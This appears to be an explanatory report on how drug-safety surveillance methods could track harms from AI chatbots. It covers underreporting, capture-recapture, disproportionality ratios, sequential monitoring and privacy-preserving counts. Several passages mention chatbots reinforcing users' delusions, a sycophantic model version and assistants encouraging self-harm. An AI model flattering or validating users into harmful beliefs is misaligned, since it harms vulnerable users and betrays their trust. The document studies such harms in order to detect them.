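In 1976 the British drug-safety physician Bill Inman proposed a list of reasons why doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". Later researchers added to it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) sorted the findings of 65 studies by these reasons. The last column of the table is a judgement about AI assistants, because these studies provide no data on them.

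| Reason | What it means for a health professional | Share of studies that mention it | With AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Does not recognise the reaction, or does not know what to report or where | 86% | Worse: there is no established channel |
| Lethargy | Has no time, forgets or keeps putting it off | 85% | Milder, if the app has a report button |
| Complacency | Believes that only safe drugs reach the market | 46% | Unclear: most chatbots need no approval, but users may trust a famous company |
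| Diffidence | Fears looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | Worse: the chats may be embarrassing |
| Insecurity | Thinks it nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was responsible | 34% | Mixed: a transcript proves what the assistant wrote, but not what it caused |
| No form to hand | Cannot find the form when needed | 34% | Milder, for the same reason as lethargy |
| Legal fears | Worries about being drawn into a lawsuit | 29% | Milder for doctors, who did not prescribe the chatbot |
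| Indifference | Thinks that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 28% | About the same |

The percentages are shares of studies, not of people. In the studies that mention ignorance, an average of 38% of respondents gave it as a reason for not reporting. Surveys also reveal little about reactions that respondents never noticed. In the survey described in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 43 of the 55 professionals who had never filed a report said they would have done so if they had ever suspected a reaction. But García-Abeijon and colleagues cite estimates that drug reactions cause 3.5 to 10% of hospital admissions, so some of the 43 had probably seen a reaction and mistaken it for something else.

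Patients give similar reasons for not reporting. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found only 13 studies that had asked them. Ignorance was a reason in ten of the studies, and some patients thought reporting was the clinician's job. Three studies found that more educated people were more likely to report. Patients sent just 9% of all drug reports in 2014, so drug surveillance relies mainly on professionals.

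That is a problem for AI assistants, because nobody prescribes them. A doctor who prescribes a drug knows that the patient takes it and may ask about side effects at the next appointment. With a chatbot, the first professional to see a harmed user may be an emergency doctor who has no reason to ask about chatbot use. Users may not report the harm either. A man who believes ChatGPT helped him make a great discovery sees nothing to report, and once he recovers he may be too ashamed to describe what happened. His family could report for him, but Morrin and colleagues' data suggest that many such users have withdrawn from their families.

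A report button in the assistant would make reporting easier for users, but it would help relatives less, because they usually have no access to the account.

### What raises the reporting rate

Training healthcare professionals increases their reporting of adverse drug reactions, at least for a while. Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies from large hospitals in high-income countries. An education session combined with a reminder card and a report form roughly tripled the number of reports (plausible range 1.5 to 5.9 times as many). Reports of previously unknown reactions, the most useful kind for discovery, rose almost fivefold. In one study, adding questions about drug reactions to a hospital discharge form doubled the number of reports. The reviewers rated the certainty of all this evidence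 as low.

The method of teaching may matter. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found a clear effect for workshops, but its result for telephone-based training was compatible with no effect. The gains also fade. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes a trial that used posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders. The odds of reporting at one medical centre were 74 times those at two comparison centres, but the number of reports then gradually declined.

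An AI company cannot run workshops for hundreds of millions of users. It could add a button for reporting harm to its app, but the closest equivalent in Shalviri and colleagues' review is a link to the report form in hospitals' electronic patient records, and the evidence was too weak to tell whether the link helped. A company could test its own button by showing it to a random half of users and comparing the two groups' reports.

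It would have to measure more than the total number of reports, though. None of the 15 studies counted false reports. If a campaign tripled all reporting, the imaginary assistant's 100 cases would produce 18 reports a month instead of 6, and the 200 unrelated episodes would produce 36 instead of 12. Investigators would have three times as many reports to read, and still only one in three would concern a harm the assistant had caused.

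### Estimating the cases that nobody reported

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the population they caught the first time. Epidemiologists apply this method, called capture-recapture, to lists of patients.

Suppose that a support group has a list of 60 chatbot cases, an incident database has 40, and 8 cases appear on both. The support group therefore knows of 8 of the database's 40 cases, or one in five. If the lists are independent, meaning that a case on one is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other, the support group should know of one in five of all cases. Its 60 cases are then a fifth of the total, which makes 300:

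*N* = 60 × 40 / 8 = 300

This formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when there is no overlap. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

*N* = (61 × 41) / 9 − 1 ≈ 277

The two lists together contain 92 different cases, so about 185 would be on neither. The formula in *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a 95% confidence interval of 136 to 417 for the total. The interval is this wide because only 8 cases are on both lists.

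The two French estimates of kidney injuries used this method. In Amiens, Rey and colleagues had 445 cases from hospital records and 36 from the reporting system, with 27 on both lists, which gives an estimated total of 593. In Angers, Rolland and colleagues had 460 and 67 cases, with 59 on both lists, and used Chapman's correction to estimate a total of 521. The reports were anonymous in the national database, but the researchers could match them to patients because the regional drug-safety centres had kept the original records.

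Chatbot cases would be harder to match because a support group may promise anonymity and a newspaper may change a user's name. If investigators failed to recognise two of the eight shared cases, the simple formula would give 400 instead of 300. The method also requires every case on both lists to be real and to meet the same definition, but trained raters often disagree about whether a report describes a delusion.

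Independence is the least plausible assumption for chatbots, because press coverage adds cases to both lists. The AI Incident Database gets most of its chatbot cases from the news, and some people, like Jim, the Grok user, find a support group through news coverage. A family whose story is in the newspapers is therefore more likely than others to appear on both lists.

Suppose there are really 300 cases, and the press covers 20 of them, which all end up on both lists. The support group finds 40 of the other 280 cases and the database includes 20, independently of each other, so by chance they share about 3. The lists still have 60 and 40 cases, but now 23 overlap, and the simple formula gives 60 × 40 / 23, or about 104, barely a third of the true number. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* warns that capture-recapture underestimates the total in this way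 when a case on one list is more likely to be on the other.

Investigators who know which cases the press covered can set those aside. The remaining lists give 40 × 20 / 3, or 267, and adding back the 20 covered cases makes 287, close to the true total. In practice, an overlap of only 3 cases would leave a huge margin of error. Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. For example, if lawyers tell families who sue to stay away from support groups, few cases will appear on both a list of lawsuits and a list of support-group members.

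Rey and colleagues acknowledge that with only two lists, no statistical test can show whether they are independent. A third list helps. *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017* combined three sources in a model that allowed each pair to be related. For chatbots, the third list could come from hospitals that ask every psychiatric patient about AI use, regardless of press coverage. Even three lists can't account for a user who lives alone, never sees a doctor and tells nobody, because that person has no chance of being on any of them.

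### How reporting rates change over time

A rise in reports can mean more harm or just more reporting. Drug-safety researchers have long suspected that reports about a new drug peak around the end of its second year on the market and then decline, perhaps because doctors lose interest once the side effects are familiar. This pattern, called the Weber effect, is far from universal. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) examined 62 drugs approved from 2006 to 2010 and found little evidence of it in the FDA's database, according to a summary in Reactions Weekly, *Little evidence of Weber effect in US FAERS* (2014). *Diverging Safety Signals* found the pattern for only one of three spinal muscular atrophy drugs in the European Union. Companies often replace an AI model within months, so a two-year cycle would be hard to observe for a single model.

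Publicity can have a much faster effect. When patients in New Zealand switched to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine, the national centre received 6 reports a month before any media coverage and an average of 79 a month during four months of television coverage, according to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*. After print coverage, the average was about 26. Some patients may have felt worse because the news led them to expect side effects (the nocebo effect), so the increase may include new symptoms as well as ones that would otherwise have gone unreported.

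Official warnings don't reliably cause such surges. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared reports before and after FDA alerts, and before and after sham alerts dated five quarters earlier. In the short term, reports rose by at least half after 7 of 43 real alerts and after 7 of 43 sham ones. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, a company that analyses FDA reports and so has an interest in their reliability. The comparison could also hide a modest surge, because the sham alerts fell earlier in each drug's life, when reports may have been growing quickly for other reasons. The paper also cites studies of individual drugs that did find surges, including a study of muscle damage from statins after an alert about one drug in the class.

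News about chatbot harms resembles the New Zealand case more than a routine FDA alert, because it reaches the public directly and often involves a death. If coverage of a lawsuit raised the reporting rate from 6% to 18%, the imaginary assistant's reports would triple while cases stayed at 100 a month. If the company released an update that same week, people could easily blame the update for the increase. Publicity about one product can also distort comparisons with others.

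The date each harm began helps show whether a surge in reports comes from news coverage or a faulty update. People prompted by a news story will often describe something that happened months earlier, whereas harms from a faulty update must begin after its release. The report form could also ask what led the person to report. Both questions add little work, but they have to be on the form before the surge begins.

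## Statistics that find a pattern in reports

An office that collects reports about AI assistants usually doesn't know how many people use each one or what share of harms goes unreported, so it can't calculate rates of harm from its reports. It can still check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. Drug regulators routinely do this and call it disproportionality analysis. The method uses a product's other reports in place of its unknown number of users, because a popular assistant attracts more complaints of every kind. For example, 50 reports of delusions would be alarming if an assistant had 200 reports in total, but unremarkable if it had 10,000.

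Suppose that an office has 4,200 reports, 200 of them about Assistant A:

| | Delusion | Other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 6 | 194 | 200 |
| All other assistants | 20 | 3,980 | 4,000 |
| Total | 26 | 4,174 | 4,200 |

Delusions make up 3% of the reports about A and 0.5% of the reports about the others. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

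PRR = (6 / 200) / (20 / 4,000) = 0.03 / 0.005 = 6

The reporting odds ratio (ROR), which the Dutch drug-safety centre Lareb uses according to *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs*, compares delusion reports with the other reports instead of with all reports:

ROR = (6 / 194) / (20 / 3,980) ≈ 6.2

The two measures are close whenever the harm makes up a small share of reports.

A ratio of 6 could still be luck. Delusions account for 26 of the 4,200 reports, so if they had nothing to do with the product, A's 200 reports would include about 1.2 of them. The chi-squared test measures how far the whole table departs from that pattern. Yates's correction makes it stricter for small counts by subtracting half the total, *N*/2, from the difference between the table's diagonal products (6 × 3,980 and 194 × 20):

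χ² = 4,200 × (20,000 − 2,100)² / (200 × 4,000 × 26 × 4,174) ≈ 15.5

When product and harm are unrelated, chance produces a value of 4 or more about one time in 20.

Many analysts still use the thresholds from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), which are at least 3 reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. The pair of A and delusions meets all three. Evans and his co-authors tested the thresholds on 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain's Yellow Card database, where 481 pairs of drug and reaction passed between 1996 and 1998. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew, 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating, and 17%, or about 80 pairs, needed further evaluation.

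Experts then read the individual reports for each pair that passes. In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) use "signal" only for a suspicion strong enough to investigate, and call the statistical result a "signal of disproportionate reporting". They also warn against reading the ratio as a risk. A PRR of 6 doesn't mean that A's users are six times as likely to develop delusions. If A's developer fixed an unrelated fault and A's other complaints fell from 194 to 97, the PRR would rise to almost 12, even though there were still only six reports of delusions. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated the evidence for cause or used the ratios to compare the safety of different drugs.

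### Shrinking the ratios of small counts

Ratios become unreliable when the counts are tiny. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) compares 1 report where 0.001 were expected with 100 reports where 0.1 were expected. Both give a ratio of 1,000, but the single report could be a typing error.

Statisticians therefore pull such ratios towards 1, a step called shrinkage. The information component (IC), a measure associated with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, does it by adding half a report to both the observed and the expected count:

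IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

An IC of 0 means that the observed count matches the expected one, and each extra unit means that the ratio between them doubles. The single report now has an IC of log₂(1.5 / 0.501), or about 1.6, while the 100 reports have an IC of log₂(100.5 / 0.6), or about 7.4. For Assistant A, the IC is log₂(6.5 / 1.74), or about 1.9.

Analysts usually require the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 0. The formula in *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, gives a lower end of about 0.49 for A, so the pair passes. For the single report it is about −2.2, which is too low.

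The FDA uses an empirical Bayes method, the Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker. It estimates how much to shrink each ratio from the whole database, rather than always adding half a report. Software first calculates an expected count for every pair of drug and reaction, within groups such as age and sex. It then looks for the distribution of true ratios that best explains all the observed counts. That distribution is a blend of two gamma curves, so it can describe many ordinary pairs and a few exceptional ones. The software combines this distribution with each pair's own count to get a range of plausible ratios for that pair. A common threshold requires the bottom of the range, which the true ratio has only a 5% chance of falling below, to be at least 2.

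In a simplified version with one gamma curve, whose parameters are α and β, the estimate for a pair is (observed + α) / (expected + β). Setting both parameters to 0.5 gives the same ratio as the information component, 3.7 for Assistant A. In a database where most ratios are close to 1, the best-fitting values might both be 2, and A's estimate would drop to 8 / 3.24, or about 2.5. The bottom of the range would be 1.7 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so A would fail the threshold of 2 either way. It comfortably passes the thresholds of Evans and colleagues, so with six reports the result depends on the method.

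### When underreporting cancels out

The median study of drug reactions found that 94% go unreported, but underreporting doesn't necessarily distort the ratios. Suppose A's users report every harm half as often as other people do. A's row would shrink to 3 delusions among 100 reports, and the PRR would still be 6. Or suppose people rarely report delusions, whichever assistant they use. The delusion column would shrink by the same factor in both rows, leaving the ROR unchanged and the PRR nearly unchanged. Underreporting cancels out as long as each reporting rate is a factor for the product multiplied by a factor for the harm. It still widens the margin of error, because there are fewer reports.

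It does not cancel out when people report one particular combination unusually often. If a news story about A and delusions triples those reports and no others, A has 18 among 212:

PRR = (18 / 212) / 0.005 ≈ 17

The ratio has almost tripled although A's behavior has stayed the same. A story that tripled delusion reports about every assistant would distort the ratio far less. Delusion reports would then make up 18 of the 212 reports about A and 60 of the 4,040 about the other assistants, which gives a PRR of 5.7.

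Evidence on how often publicity distorts real reporting ratios is mixed. After a British television programme about antidepressants in May 2003, suicide rose from 0.5% to 2.3% of the reports about one class of these drugs, according to Pariente, Daveluy and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of Date of Drug Marketing on Disproportionality Measures in Pharmacovigilance*. But *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* found that after FDA warnings or label changes, the reporting odds ratio (ROR) rose for 14 drugs and fell for 17. The study concludes that this bias does not exist in the FDA's database, but 31 drugs is a small sample for such a broad conclusion. The British case is probably the better guide for chatbots, because they also attract media coverage.

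Publicity about one assistant can also hide a problem with another, an effect called masking. Suppose Assistant B becomes notorious and draws 180 extra delusion reports. The comparison row then has 200 delusion reports among 4,180, or 4.8%, so A's 3% looks reassuringly low, with a PRR of 0.63. Cutroneo and colleagues advise analysts who suspect masking to repeat the calculation without the competing reports (here, B's).

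Other reports about A can also cause masking. If 400 more users complain about A's tax advice, only 6 of A's 600 reports are about delusions. The PRR drops to 2 and chi-squared to about 1.5, so the pair no longer passes. A company that made trivial complaints very easy to submit could produce the same effect, intentionally or not.

Duplicates matter most when there are few reports. If three of A's six delusion reports are relatives' accounts of cases already reported, A really has 3 delusion reports among 197 reports. The PRR is then about 3 and chi-squared about 2, which is not enough to flag a signal. Data taken from the press contain many duplicates. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found that 71 news articles described only 36 cases.

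Testing thousands of pairs also produces false positives by chance. An office that tracked 50 assistants and 100 harms would test 5,000 pairs, and if the test wrongly flagged 2% of harmless pairs, the office would have about 100 false leads. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, point out that the PRR and ROR treat each pair separately and so can inflate the share of false discoveries.

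One way to correct for multiple testing is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results by how surprising they are and sets a cut-off that limits the expected share of false positives among those that pass. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics, added it to the three thresholds of Evans and colleagues. A review of 92 drug-safety studies, which Cutroneo and colleagues cite, found that most did not deal adequately with multiple testing.

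### How well the statistics work for drugs

To evaluate these measures, researchers need a reference set of drug and reaction pairs, some known to be real and others almost certainly not. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, built one from the safety changes that the FDA approved for drug labels in 2013. They started with 975 candidate changes and kept only those that were new, hard to dispute and testable, which left 62 real pairs after they merged related terms. They created 75 false pairs by matching drugs and reactions from the same list at random and checking that the label did not mention the reaction. The whole set covers 44 drugs.

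The dates matter because many earlier tests used reactions that doctors had known about for years. Once a reaction is on the label, doctors may report it more often, or stop prescribing the drug to patients at risk. A statistic that finds old reactions in today's data may therefore do worse on new ones. If researchers know when a label changed, they can check whether a statistic would have found the reaction using only the reports from before the change.

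Researchers often summarise performance as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen real pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing (*Methods for drug safety signal detection*). In *A Method to Combine Signals from Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (2015), spontaneous reports and electronic health records each had an AUC of 0.76 on their own, and insurance claims had 0.78. Adding either health records or claims to the reports raised the AUC to 0.82.

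An AUC of 0.76 is useful for deciding which reports to read first, but much of the reading can still be wasted. Suppose that 50 of the 5,000 assistant-harm pairs are real, and that the scores of real and false pairs follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that caught 28 of the 50 real pairs would also flag about 990 false ones. Evans and colleagues did much better, since 70% of the pairs they flagged were known reactions, but new drugs have many real side effects to find. For AI assistants, nobody knows what share of the possible pairs is real. Nobody can measure an AUC for them yet either, because experts have no agreed list of proven chatbot harms.

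### Watching the counts over time

Reports arrive continuously, and an office wants to notice a problem early without raising a false alarm every few weeks. If an analyst runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is far higher than 5%.

The maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed for monitoring vaccines and drugs, sets one limit for the whole period. At each check, the analyst compares two explanations of the reports so far. Either they are arriving at the expected rate, or they are arriving at whatever higher rate fits them best. If *c* reports have arrived and the expected number is *μ*, the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, makes the second explanation fit better by a factor of e^(*μ* − *c*) × (*c* / *μ*)^*c*. The test uses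 the logarithm of that factor:

LLR = *μ* − *c* + *c* ln(*c* / *μ*)

When *c* is below *μ*, the analyst sets the LLR to zero. The limit depends on how long monitoring will last. For a year with 72 expected reports, a limit of about 3.9 keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5%. Tan and colleagues list a free software package, Sequential, that implements the test.

The harm from the imaginary assistant in the earlier sections leads to about 6 reports a month. If the harm doubles at the start of the year and reports arrive at the new average of 12 a month, the LLR is 2.3 after one month and 4.6 after two, which is over the limit.

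Detection takes longer if the doubling follows six normal months, because the earlier reports dilute the later ones. The LLR would then take four months to pass the limit. An office could restart the count with every model release, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm. The test also assumes that the expected number of reports is right, so a news story that doubled reporting would set it off just as a faulty update would.

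Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed, so they don't need an expected total. They repeat the comparison as each report arrives. One of their tests works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each report that it comes from, say, men aged 18 to 29. The odds are set so that the analyst can expect to profit only if the group's share of reports is more than double its share of the people exposed. If it isn't, the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. Because Dai and colleagues tested 29 groups at once, they required the stake to grow 290-fold before flagging a group.

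The tests used American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. All versions flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, between February 22 and April 20. The researchers were replaying old data and knew from published cases which condition to look for. They also had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated by multiplying separate figures for age and sex.

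Dai and colleagues also work out how much unequal reporting the method can tolerate. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, and its members file at most *b* times as many reports per harm as the average, its risk is at least β / *b* times the average. Suppose the group is the users of a new model version, which handles 20% of an assistant's conversations but appears in half of the delusion reports, so β is 2.5. If these users file at most 1.25 times as many reports per delusion as the average, delusions are at least twice as common with that version as on average. The calculation requires the 20% figure, which the company can get by counting conversations by version without reading them.

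### What counts as a product and as a harm

The model behind a name like "ChatGPT" changes, whereas a drug's active ingredient is the same in every box. Two people using the same model may also have different custom instructions and stored memories, so analysts have to decide what goes in the first column of the table.

If analysts define the product too narrowly, the counts become too small to use. Six delusion reports spread evenly over three versions of A leave two for each, below the minimum of three. Too broad a definition may hide a faulty version's problem among the reports on sound ones. If all six delusion reports concern a version with only 50 of A's 200 reports, that version has a PRR of 24 against the other assistants, four times the PRR for A as a whole. It makes sense to run the analysis at several levels, for example by company, by model version and by the app built on the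 model. Custom instructions are more like a second drug that some patients take alongside the first, so analysts could compare reports with and without them.

The version of a model may matter. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found a high number of cases after OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o, though the study's design cannot show that the model caused them.

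New versions can also look worse than they are. In Pariente and colleagues' study, escitalopram had been on the British market for only a few months when the television programme about antidepressants aired. Over the whole period, suicide made up 1.4% of escitalopram's reports and 0.6% of those for five older drugs. But most of escitalopram's reports came after the broadcast, while the older drugs also had years of earlier reports, a smaller share of which involved suicide. Among reports made after the programme, the shares were 1.6% for escitalopram and 2.5% for the older drugs. An AI model released just before a scandal would look worse for the same reason, and comparing only reports from the same months would remove most of this bias.

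The choice of comparison products is just as important. If every assistant agrees too readily with deluded users, delusions will make up a similar share of reports about all of them, and every ratio will be close to 1. Drug databases cover thousands of unrelated medicines, so a side effect common to all antidepressants still stands out. An AI database would need reports about other products, such as search engines and social media, to reveal a harm that all assistants share.

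People who are already ill may also prefer certain products. If lonely or psychotic users favour companion apps, those apps will receive more reports of delusions even if they do no harm. Drug researchers call this confounding by indication, and they sometimes respond by comparing a drug only with others for the same condition. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that this comparison can hide a real harm. A cancer drug that damages the heart may look normal beside other cancer drugs because many of them damage it too. A companion app that causes delusions could likewise look normal beside other companion apps if many of them do too.

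These statistics can also miss an assistant's contribution to a common illness. Each month, 200 of the imaginary assistant's users would have a first episode of psychosis anyway, and the assistant causes 100 more. If other assistants cause none, and families report all episodes at the same rate, psychosis will make up about 1.5 times as large a share of reports about this assistant as of reports about the others. The PRR threshold of 2 would miss this difference however many reports came in. A rule that required only that the lower limit of the ROR exceed 1 would have about an even chance of catching it after about 24 reports, which would take less than two months to arrive. However, that rule would also flag many more small differences that have innocent explanations.

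The harm needs a definition too. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), there is still no standard classification of AI incidents. If one clerk files A's cases under "delusion", another under "mania" and a third under "AI psychosis", each label may have fewer than three reports. A label such as "mental health" can be too broad. If 20 of A's 200 reports fell under it and 300 of the other 4,000, the PRR would be only 1.3.

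Harpaz and colleagues dealt with this for drugs by grouping related medical terms, such as five kinds of movement disorder, and giving each group a narrow and a broad definition. The same method could work for medical outcomes in reports about chatbots. Grouping reports by what the assistant did would be harder, because trained raters often disagree about whether a chatbot encouraged harm.

### Attempts with AI incident data

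Nobody seems to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI incident reports, but some of the groundwork exists. In January 2026, TIME reported on a tool that uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of harm and severity. Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and colleagues developed the tool but had not yet fully validated it.

Even consistently labelled entries can represent very different numbers of people. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* examined how often conversational AI encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it among US users. It found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries included individual cases, safety tests and an OpenAI statement about its users. Because of that statement, the estimated number of harms ranged from 10,014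 to 110,025. A two-by-two table would count one person's death and a company-wide estimate as one report each.

The closest attempt borrows from epidemic surveillance. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to infer from incident data whether a harm was rare, expanding or under control. They tested the approach on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision during testing within ten days, and the miles they drive each year. This gave them a nearly complete record to compare with the AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage.

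The two records had little in common. Their monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, and allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.20. The researchers also used each record to sort the months into phases, and the two sets of phases agreed barely more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.06. They concluded that experts who know the industry must interpret such data. By reading the incident reports, the researchers could identify when the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise expanded or withdrew, but people who follow the industry would already have known that.

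A ratio would not necessarily correct the bias in data like these. Dividing by a product's other reports corrects for its popularity, but not for journalists' selection of particular combinations of product and harm, such as a famous chatbot and a teenager's suicide. The California comparison was possible because companies had to disclose both collisions and miles. For AI assistants, the nearest equivalent to miles is the number of users or conversations for each model version.

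## Counting harms with differential privacy and secure aggregation

A company can count the users of each model version without reading their conversations. Counting the users who were harmed is more sensitive. If a user's phone reports that they had a delusion, for example, that report discloses an illness. Statisticians and cryptographers have developed ways to compute the total without identifying the people in it.

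Suppose an assistant has 10 million users. At the end of the month, a program on each user's device decides whether the assistant harmed that user and stores a 1 for yes or a 0 for no. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the program never makes a mistake. If 100 users have a 1 on their device, the developer wants to learn that total.

### Adding noise on each device

Interviewers who ask embarrassing questions have a similar problem. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner suggested giving each interviewee a spinner that the interviewer cannot see. In one version, the interviewee answers truthfully if the spinner lands on "true", which happens with a known probability *p*, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. A single "yes" proves little, but the interviewer knows the probability that an answer was reversed and can correct the total for it.

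A phone can use a random number instead of a spinner. If *p* is 0.731, about 26.9% of the unharmed users' phones send a false "yes". With no harm at all, the developer would expect 2,689,414 "yes" answers from 10 million users. The 100 real cases raise that to 2,689,460. To estimate the number of cases, the developer subtracts the expected false answers and rescales the rest:

cases = (yes answers − (1 − *p*) × *n*) / (2*p* − 1)

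The 100 cases add only 46 "yes" answers, while the number of false ones varies by about 1,400 from month to month. After rescaling, the estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 3,034. When the harm is rare, Warner's variance formula reduces to:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1) × √*n* ≈ 0.96 × √*n*

An estimate has to be about three standard errors above zero before a developer can be confident that it isn't just noise. In a population of 10 million users, that takes about 9,100 cases, or 0.09% of users. The 0.07% of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania would fall below that threshold. More users help, because cases grow in proportion to the number of users and the error grows only with the square root of that number, but detecting a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 would take 83 billion users.

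The method needs far fewer respondents when the trait is common. Warner calculated that if half the population has the trait and *p* is 0.75, a survey of 400 people is as precise as an ordinary survey of 100 truthful people. With a rare harm, nearly every "yes" is false. A cleverer scheme would not help much, since *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011) proves that any method in which each device protects its own answer this way has an error of roughly √*n* or more, unless the devices and the collector exchange a great many rounds of messages.

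### What epsilon promises

The odd value of 0.731 comes from differential privacy, a definition that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It compares two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular person's record and the other doesn't. A method is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible results,

Pr[result in *E*, with her record] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[result in *E*, without it]

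and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much one person can matter. At ε = 0 she has no effect, so the results are useless. At ε = 1 her record can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. Many systems use a looser form, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, a system for summarising chatbot use, write with an extra term δ on the right-hand side. Roughly speaking, δ is the chance that the promise fails, and designers set it very low, for example at 1 in 10 billion.

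In randomised response, a harmed user's phone sends "yes" with probability *p* and an unharmed user's with probability 1 − *p*. Setting the ratio of these probabilities to *e* gives *p* = 0.731. If an insurer thought a user had a 1 in 100,000 chance of having been harmed and then intercepted that user's "yes", it should raise its estimate to about 2.7 in 100,000.

A developer could get a more accurate count by choosing a larger ε, but the individual answers would then reveal more. The table shows what happens if each of the 10 million phones spends the whole of ε on one yes-or-no answer:

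| ε | Phones that answer truthfully | False "yes" answers | Standard error | Chance that a given "yes" is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 million | 3,034 | 0.003% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 180,000 | 436 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3,350 | 58 | 3% |
| 16 | 99.99999% | 1 | 1 | 99% |

At ε = 8, the 100 cases are still less than two standard errors from zero. At ε = 16, the count is very accurate, but anyone who sees the answers has a nearly perfect list of the harmed users. Mathematics can't determine which row is acceptable. Dwork told Harvard's engineering school that audiences always begin by asking her how to choose epsilon, but that using the technology is always a policy decision.

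### Adding noise to the total

Randomised response is a form of local differential privacy, in which each device adds its own noise. In the central form, a trusted collector receives all the true answers, adds them up and adds noise only to the total. The noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The chance that the noise is larger than *t* in either direction is *e*^(−ε*t*), and its standard error is √2 / ε.

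One user can change the total by at most 1. This shifts the noise curve sideways by at most 1, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most *e*^ε, as the definition requires. At ε = 1, the standard error is about 1.4, however many users there are, so the published figure for 100 cases would be between 97 and 103 about 95% of the time. The number of cases already varies by about 10 from month to month by chance, so the noise adds very little to the developer's uncertainty.

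The central form is also accurate enough for finer comparisons. Suppose 2 million of the 10 million users have a new model version that doubles their risk. The developer would expect 40 cases among them instead of 20, and noise of 1.4 would barely affect that difference.

But the collector has to hold the list of harmed users, if only briefly. The guide to differential privacy from NIST, the US standards agency, says that distrust of the data collector is often the main reason for using the technique. A court could order an AI company to keep the list, as one ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

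### Adding up numbers that no server can read

Secure aggregation removes the need for a trusted collector. The simplest version uses two servers under separate control and arithmetic that wraps around, as a clock does. If the numbers wrap at 1,000, then 417 + 584 = 1,001 becomes 1. Each phone picks a random number for Server A and gives Server B whatever number makes the two add up to its true answer:

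| | True answer | Share for Server A | Share for Server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 417 | 584 |
| Ben | 0 | 902 | 98 |
| Chloe | 1 | 256 | 745 |
| Total, wrapped at 1,000 | 2 | 575 | 427 |

Server A receives only random numbers. Server B's numbers look random too, because without Ana's other share, 584 is as likely to come from a 0 as from a 1. Each server adds up its own column, and the two totals give 575 + 427 = 1,002, which wraps to 2, the number of cases. Neither server's shares reveal whose cases they are. If the servers pooled the individual shares instead of the totals, they could reconstruct every answer.

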